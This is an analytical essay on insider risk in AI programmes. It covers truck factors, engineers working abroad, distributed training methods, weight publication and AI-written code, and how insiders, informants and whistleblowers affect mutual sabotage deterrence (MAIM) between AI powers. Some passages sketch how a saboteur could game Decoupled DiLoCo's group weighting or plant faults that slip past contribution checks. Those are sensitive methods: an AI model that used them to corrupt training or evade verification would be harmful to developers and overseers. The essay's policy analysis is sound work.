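
Software researchers measure dependence on individuals with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose sudden loss would put a project in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. They began by scoring how well each developer knew each file:

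score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if she created the file and 0 if she didn't. D is the number of changes she made to it, and A is the number other people made. She counts as an author if her score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for that file.

The method then removes the person who authored the most files, then the next, until fewer than half the files have an author left. Suppose 100 files have one author each, and four people authored 40, 30, 20 and 10 of them. Removing the first person leaves 60 files with an author. Removing the second leaves 30, so the truck factor is two.

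Of the 133 projects, 34 percent depended on one developer and 31 percent on two. Linux had the highest truck factor, 57, even though Avelino and colleagues left out its drivers. When they asked developers whether losing the people a project depended on would cause trouble, those from 24 projects agreed and those from 27 disagreed. Most of those who disagreed said someone else could take over. Documentation was by far the developers' most common suggestion for limiting the damage.

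Two later studies looked at projects that had actually lost all their core developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed popular projects, and *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on a much larger sample that included less popular ones.

| | Popular projects (2019) | Larger sample (2024) |
|---|---|---|
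| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Attracted a new core developer afterwards | 41% of those | 27% of those |
| Recoveries that relied on one newcomer | 86% | 96% |

The difference between 16 and 90 percent is partly due to popularity, but the definitions probably matter too. The 2019 study counted a developer as gone only if someone else changed the project at least a year after her last contribution, so it recorded no loss if everybody stopped at once. Both studies suggest that a single newcomer can often rescue a project, but that most projects never get one.

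The people who rescued popular projects did so mainly because they used the software themselves. A laboratory's private code has no outside users who could step in, but the company can pay for replacements. One developer of IPython, a programming tool, told the 2016 researchers that if its four main people left, the project would simply hire others.

Newcomers to the popular projects said their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. An AI company that restricts access after a defection may therefore find it harder to replace the people who left.

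### Staff and servers in different countries

An engineer can leave a country and keep her job, as most of the Russian IT workers who moved abroad in 2022 did, according to the Russian government. A company can also keep its engineers in one country and use servers in another. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, for The Wall Street Journal, that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre.

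Sending 80 terabytes over a 1-gigabit line would have taken about a week. The engineers came home with only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, according to an extract on the technology site Slashdot. That was roughly a hundredth the size of the input data and would have fitted on one of the drives. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

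Working this way gives a company chips it can't legally buy at home, but its engineers are abroad with their passports and a finished model, and could defect with it. A stricter Chinese travel ban would reduce that risk but also make such trips harder. Engineers could stay in China and control the rented servers online, but the company would still depend on the data centre's owner and the host government. The Malaysian data centre had already asked the company to register a local entity because Nvidia and its suppliers were auditing users more strictly.

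### Training one model at many sites

If engineers could easily train a leading model on scattered machines, a breakaway group would have less need for a large data centre. But chips normally exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years with the simplest method of exchanging these updates.

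DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for a while. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved and combine the changes. In the simplest version, with M sites,

new weights = old weights − (1/M) × the sum of (old weights − each site's weights)

which is just the average of the sites' weights. If they do this every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send 500 times less data and lose only a little quality.

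The loss grows when links are slow or there are many sites. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests with eight machines connected at 100 megabits per second. When the machines exchanged updates every 100 steps, they spent only 36 percent of the time computing. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight loses about a third of the training compute.

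*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, with participants free to come and go. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 is from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) called the new model "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

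The run used about 20 participants with at least eight B200 chips each. At Macrocosmos AI's price, that hardware costs $1,000 an hour, or $720,000 a month. A group of well-paid engineers might raise that much, but the resulting model would not compete with those of the company they had left. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. The compute used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would find enough hardware to catch up this decade.

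Large companies can more easily train at several sites because they can pay for fast private connections. Epoch AI has described how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, although Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains that distance still causes delays and congestion. An established programme that trained this way could keep working after losing one data centre to sabotage or a hostile local government.

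Training a model across several sites creates a new way for a programme to split. With the DiLoCo training method, every site has a full copy of the model. A team that controls one site, or the government of the country it is in, could break away with the weights and that site's machines. The company Pluralis instead divides the model among participants, so a site that broke away would have only part of it.

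### Publishing the weights

A defector has less to sell if the programme publishes its model weights. Suppose a rival values a laboratory's secret model at 100 points and the best public model at 80. An insider who gives the rival a copy of the secret model provides a gain of 20 points. If the laboratory has already published that model, the copy adds nothing. The insider can still hand over training data, unreleased models and know-how, which are then worth more relative to the weights.

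Publication also makes it easier to leave and start a competitor. Lidin and colleagues released their model, along with versions saved during training, under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use. Any member of the team could lawfully continue training from one of these versions. No research seems to have tested whether open laboratories split more often. When they do split, the damage should be smaller, because neither side loses the model and they have less to fight over in court.

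DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but some of its staff reportedly need official permission to travel abroad. Chinese officials may be protecting unreleased work, or they may think the researchers are harder to replace than any one set of weights.

### When AI writes most of the code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. If anyone who can direct the model can maintain the code, losing an engineer should do less damage. AI can also explain old code to newcomers and help write the documentation developers often recommended.

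Anthropic's engineers still choose what to build and check the results, and code is only part of their work, so the figure does not mean that the company could do without 80 percent of them. Anthropic also sells coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a high figure.

Measures such as the truck factor become less reliable too. They credit whoever submits a change, and an engineer may submit AI-written code that she doesn't fully understand. A project could then appear to have several experts when it has none. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects these estimates.

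Automation also changes what each remaining insider can do. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of committing sabotage in a year and enough access to do one unit of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.1 units a year. If 20 engineers with AI replace them, each with enough access to do five units of damage, the expected damage is still 20 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.1 units a year, but sabotage happens a fifth as often and does five times as much damage. The laboratory also has fewer people to notice it, and each of them has more code to check.

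The laboratory could reduce the damage by limiting what each engineer's AI tools may do and recording every instruction. But the laboratory would also depend more on the model. If a government barred foreign staff from using the model, as the order to Anthropic did, they might keep their jobs but be unable to do most of their work.

### Fragile or easy to repair?

One administrator with enough access can delete months of work in seconds, but a company can restore files from backups much faster than Iran could replace broken centrifuges. Version-control systems such as Git record who changed the code and when, and let engineers return to an earlier version. Investigators may also identify the culprit from system logs, as they did in most of the CERT cases.

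The cost of damage depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed. A training run on 10,000 chips would cost about $62,500 an hour at $6.25 per chip per hour, the approximate price implied by Macrocosmos AI's figure. If the run saved its progress every hour and an insider deleted the latest saved version, the company would lose an hour of work. If he instead corrupted the data and nobody noticed for three weeks, every version saved in that time would contain the same fault. The company would have to go back three weeks and would lose about $31.5 million.

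*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of how training copes with broken hardware. The method divides chips into groups that train separately, while a central program combines the results from whichever groups respond in time. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every 13 seconds. Training did useful work 40 percent of the time with all the chips in one group, compared with 86 percent when they were divided into 16 groups.

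A saboteur could send bad results instead of stopping his group. The central program gives each group a weight proportional to the square of the amount of text it reports having processed, divided by its number of training steps. An insider who doubled the reported amount would give his group four times the weight. The method is meant to handle failing machines, so this isn't a flaw in the experiment, but the results are little evidence of how well the method would resist sabotage.

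The Covenant project had to deal with dishonest strangers, so it did more to check contributions. It tested a sample of them to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and it scaled contributions so that no participant could dominate. These checks should catch someone who makes the model generally worse, but they might miss a hidden fault that appears only in rare situations.

Backups also make theft more likely. Suppose each copy of the weights has an independent 10 percent chance of destruction and a 2 percent chance of theft. With five copies instead of one, the chance of losing them all falls from 10 percent to 0.001 percent (0.1⁵), while the chance that someone steals at least one rises from 2 percent to about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵). The 0.001 percent figure is too low if the same administrator can reach every copy. Backups also do nothing to stop a rival from using a stolen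 copy.

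## Do insiders make deterrence between AI powers more or less stable?

Backups protect an AI programme against one administrator with a grudge, but they would help much less against a foreign government determined to stop the work. Some strategists think governments should threaten to stop rival projects. Insiders could make this deterrence more stable by showing rivals what a project is doing, or less stable by giving its managers a reason to hide it. Nearly everything written on the subject is argument, because there is no public evidence that one AI power has sabotaged another's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

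### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either outcome would endanger rivals, so they would disable the project before it finished. If every government expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

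Their attacks run from spying to war:

| Step | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages, hack staff devices or watch its buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights or quietly spoil a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
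| Broader hostilities | Threaten things unrelated to AI |

Staff appear in this scheme mostly as people to spy on or to use for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states collect information on the work of a developer's scientists, and say that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They add that "well-placed or extorted insiders" could tamper with weights, training data or chip factories.

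When they explain why the threats would work, however, they treat each state as a single actor that sees a danger, weighs the costs and decides. A government may not control its own AI companies. The political scientist Karl Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use a system built by an American laboratory. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gave them some reason to doubt it. A rival that threatens the United States therefore has to guess how founders and engineers will react, as well as how the president will.

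### The critics' conditions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, tested the proposal against deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which sets out seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to do the forbidden thing, and rivals must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat must seem able and willing to act. The threatened damage must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must respond to costs and benefits.

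MIRI's main objection concerns the red line. Dan Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this research to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. MIRI answers that the research might go too fast for that, and that a state could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that an attack might fail because a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or put its machines underground. MIRI's essay also reports that in a small number of tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently a co-author of the MAIM paper, concedes that nuclear deterrence is much more stable but says the article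 overstates the difficulties. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built an insurmountable lead.

A simple inequality shows where insiders matter in this dispute. Suppose a government attacks if

p × w × D > C

Suppose a government attacks a rival's AI programme when p × w × D is greater than C. Here p is the probability it gives to the rival having crossed the red line, w is the chance that an attack works, D is the loss it would avoid if the attack worked, and C is the loss it would suffer by attacking, including from retaliation. If D is 100, C is 5 and w is 0.5, the government attacks once p is above 10 percent. An insider who knows which systems matter might raise w to 0.8, which would lower the threshold to about 6 percent. This makes the threat of attack more believable, which should discourage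 the rival from trying to cross the line, but it also makes the government more willing to attack on weak evidence.

### Informants and the value of silence

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that deterrence by sabotage depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to secretly exceed the permitted level of AI. They note that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see inside the project. Managers can't easily balance staff loyalty in this way, because an engineer willing to sell secrets to Beijing might also sell them to criminals.

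Satellites can find data centres, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that better algorithms can matter as much as more hardware, and that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. An engineer on the project would have known about it in advance.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has crossed the red line. Its informants would report a real breach 70 percent of the time, and would report an imaginary one 10 percent of the time. If they report a breach, the probability rises to

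0.1 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 44 percent

If they report nothing, it falls to

0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6 percent

Most of the time the government will hear nothing from its informants, and it can wait because it trusts them to speak up. An alarm is more dangerous because it would put the government far above its threshold for attacking, even though the rival would more likely than not be innocent.

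Nuclear history gives some reason to worry about false alarms from insiders. Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist, reportedly exaggerated what he knew. Fritz Houtermans's warning reached the Americans less than a year before the German army gave up on a bomb. Because he urged them to hurry, his warning was a reason to race rather than hold back. AI Frontiers raises the related problem that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

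### Purges make silence less reassuring

A programme that suspects informants will probably look for them among foreign staff first. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They warn that removing them all would drive talent abroad, and that combining this with moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". A likely reason is that rivals would see such a project as a bid for dominance and find it harder to observe.

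In the example, suppose a purge means that informants would report a real breach only 20 percent of the time. If they are silent, the probability of a breach is now

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9 percent

The rival's project hasn't changed, but the government is more than twice as worried. If hackers can still do the damage, w stays at 0.8 and 9 percent is above the threshold for attacking. If the government also needed the lost insiders for its sabotage, w falls back to 0.5, the threshold is 10 percent, and it narrowly holds off. A purge can therefore make the opposing government both more frightened and less able to act.

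Secrecy can also mislead the people who impose it. A spy who had copied Mahdi Obeidi's over-optimistic centrifuge schedule would have accurately reported what Iraq's leaders believed, but the report would have made Iraq look closer to a bomb than it was.

China's travel restrictions and the American order against foreign users of Anthropic's models show that governments tighten control over AI staff. No public evidence shows whether either measure made a project harder for a rival to watch.

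### Whistleblowers as a check on treaties

An engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret training run is defecting. If her own government had signed a treaty against such runs, reporting one to the treaty's inspectors could be lawful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of such a treaty, would protect whistleblowers who report violations such as forbidden research or the diversion of new AI chips away from monitoring. Its drafters think that some people in a secret project may fear superintelligence, and that the risk of exposure would deter governments from cheating.

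*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests offering whistleblowers guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines whistleblowers with staff interviews and spying by national agencies. Spying may work even without the other government's cooperation.

Rewards for whistleblowers are harder to design than protections. The draft treaty's notes acknowledge that paying whistleblowers may look like paying citizens to defect. A government that sees it this way will suspect its staff more, and could carry out a purge that makes its project harder to observe.

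*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The rating covers how soon governments could set them up, and nobody has tested whether AI researchers would use them. The nuclear record is mixed. Iraq's admissions after Hussein Kamel fled suggest that fear of exposure can push a government to disclose, but Iraq had already lost a war and had inspectors in the country. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, had no treaty to protect him when he gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

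The interviews in Iraq before the 2003 invasion show how badly such a scheme can go wrong. The UN Security Council had given inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private and to take them abroad with their families. In March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on its terms. American officials presented Iraq's obstruction of interviews as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but scientists with nothing to reveal could still be afraid of their government, and investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

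Inspectors could make informants harder to identify by interviewing everybody. If they speak privately to 200 engineers and later find a hidden data centre, the government has 200 suspects. This protects the informant only if the government is unwilling to punish all 200.

### More projects to deter

Writers on MAIM have said little about what would happen if a project broke apart. An AI Frontiers article comes closest, arguing that a decentralised industry strains intelligence agencies' resources. It counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and others in Europe. Each split would give the agencies another organisation to watch.

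Whether a split also makes a breach more likely depends on what each side keeps. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of crossing the red line in a year. If it splits into two projects that are each as capable as the original, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. If they instead divide the staff and chips, and each has a 5 percent chance as a result, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, about the same as before the split.

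A group that left with copied weights and no data centre would probably be closer to the second case at first. Anthropic's founders show that a group that leaves without a data centre can eventually catch up, but no government was pressing OpenAI to stop when they left, and they were in a country with plenty of investors.

A splinter group may also be harder to deter. MAIM assumes that a threatened government can restrain its own developers. If a team moves to a third country, as Manus moved to Singapore, its old government has less control over it and the rival has to threaten the new host. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit this danger by tracking AI chips and preventing smuggling. This would work against a group that needed to buy hardware, but less well against one that rented it from a lawful owner.

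Some defections could make an attack less likely. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that states fear a large gap in capability rather than powerful AI itself, and that stealing a rival's weights narrows the gap. By that logic, an engineer who secretly gave an American laboratory's best model to China would reduce China's reason to bomb the laboratory, but would also give China a better starting point for its own project. If the engineer published the weights instead, terrorists could use them too. Hendrycks and colleagues think that releasing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

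### Cutting corners or refusing the work

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to neglect safety and security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar argument in *Against racing to AGI* about a race between states, in which speed matters more than caution. Both arguments are about competition in general, and nobody has measured how a threat of sabotage affects safety work. Developers who expected an attack might hurry through the months when a rival could still stop them, and skip tests that would take time or reveal their progress to outsiders.

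Staff could also slow the race by refusing to take part. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. These are one country's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each government scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they held back. If engineers in both countries refuse dangerous work, and this lowers a racing government's score by 1.5 points, racing scores 2.5 when the rival holds back and 0.5 when it races. Each government then does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so, which makes an agreement much easier to keep. These numbers are only illustrative, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of theirs.

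If engineers refuse in only one country, that country ends up worse off. Its rival still does best by racing. The country therefore races too, since a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0, and gets 0.5 instead of 2. This matters because American engineers can protest much more safely than Chinese ones. A government that feared this effect would have another reason to silence its staff.

Refusals have rarely hindered governments much. Iraq's nuclear programme continued after Hussain al-Shahristani refused to work on it, and the Pentagon got its deal with OpenAI despite the employees' open letter. If the people who object most strongly resign, those who remain may be more willing to do the work and less likely to report it.

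### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Six months later, Amazon said it could not restart several of the sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

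The damage lasted longer than the critics' point about rebuilding would suggest. But Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and AP described the disruption as local and limited, which supports the critics' view that destroying a building need not stop the work. The strikes were not a test of MAIM, because the sites were ordinary cloud facilities in a wider war and nothing public suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

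Insiders may affect how well states can watch each other. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that such sites can take three to five times as long to build, and note that insiders could still sabotage them. A rival would see less of an underground site from above, so it would have more reason to recruit someone who works there.

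Amazon did not say whether any of its employees were hurt, according to the Greek news site Newsit. There seem to be no public reports of staff at Amazon or any AI company resigning, refusing work, leaking or changing sides because of attacks or threats against data centres in 2025 or 2026. Press coverage of the strikes focused on damage and lost service, so a few resignations among technicians or contractors could easily have gone unreported. Even a clear reaction among staff at the Gulf sites would be weak evidence of what researchers who train models would do if a rival state threatened their project, because those researchers can work far from the machines they use.
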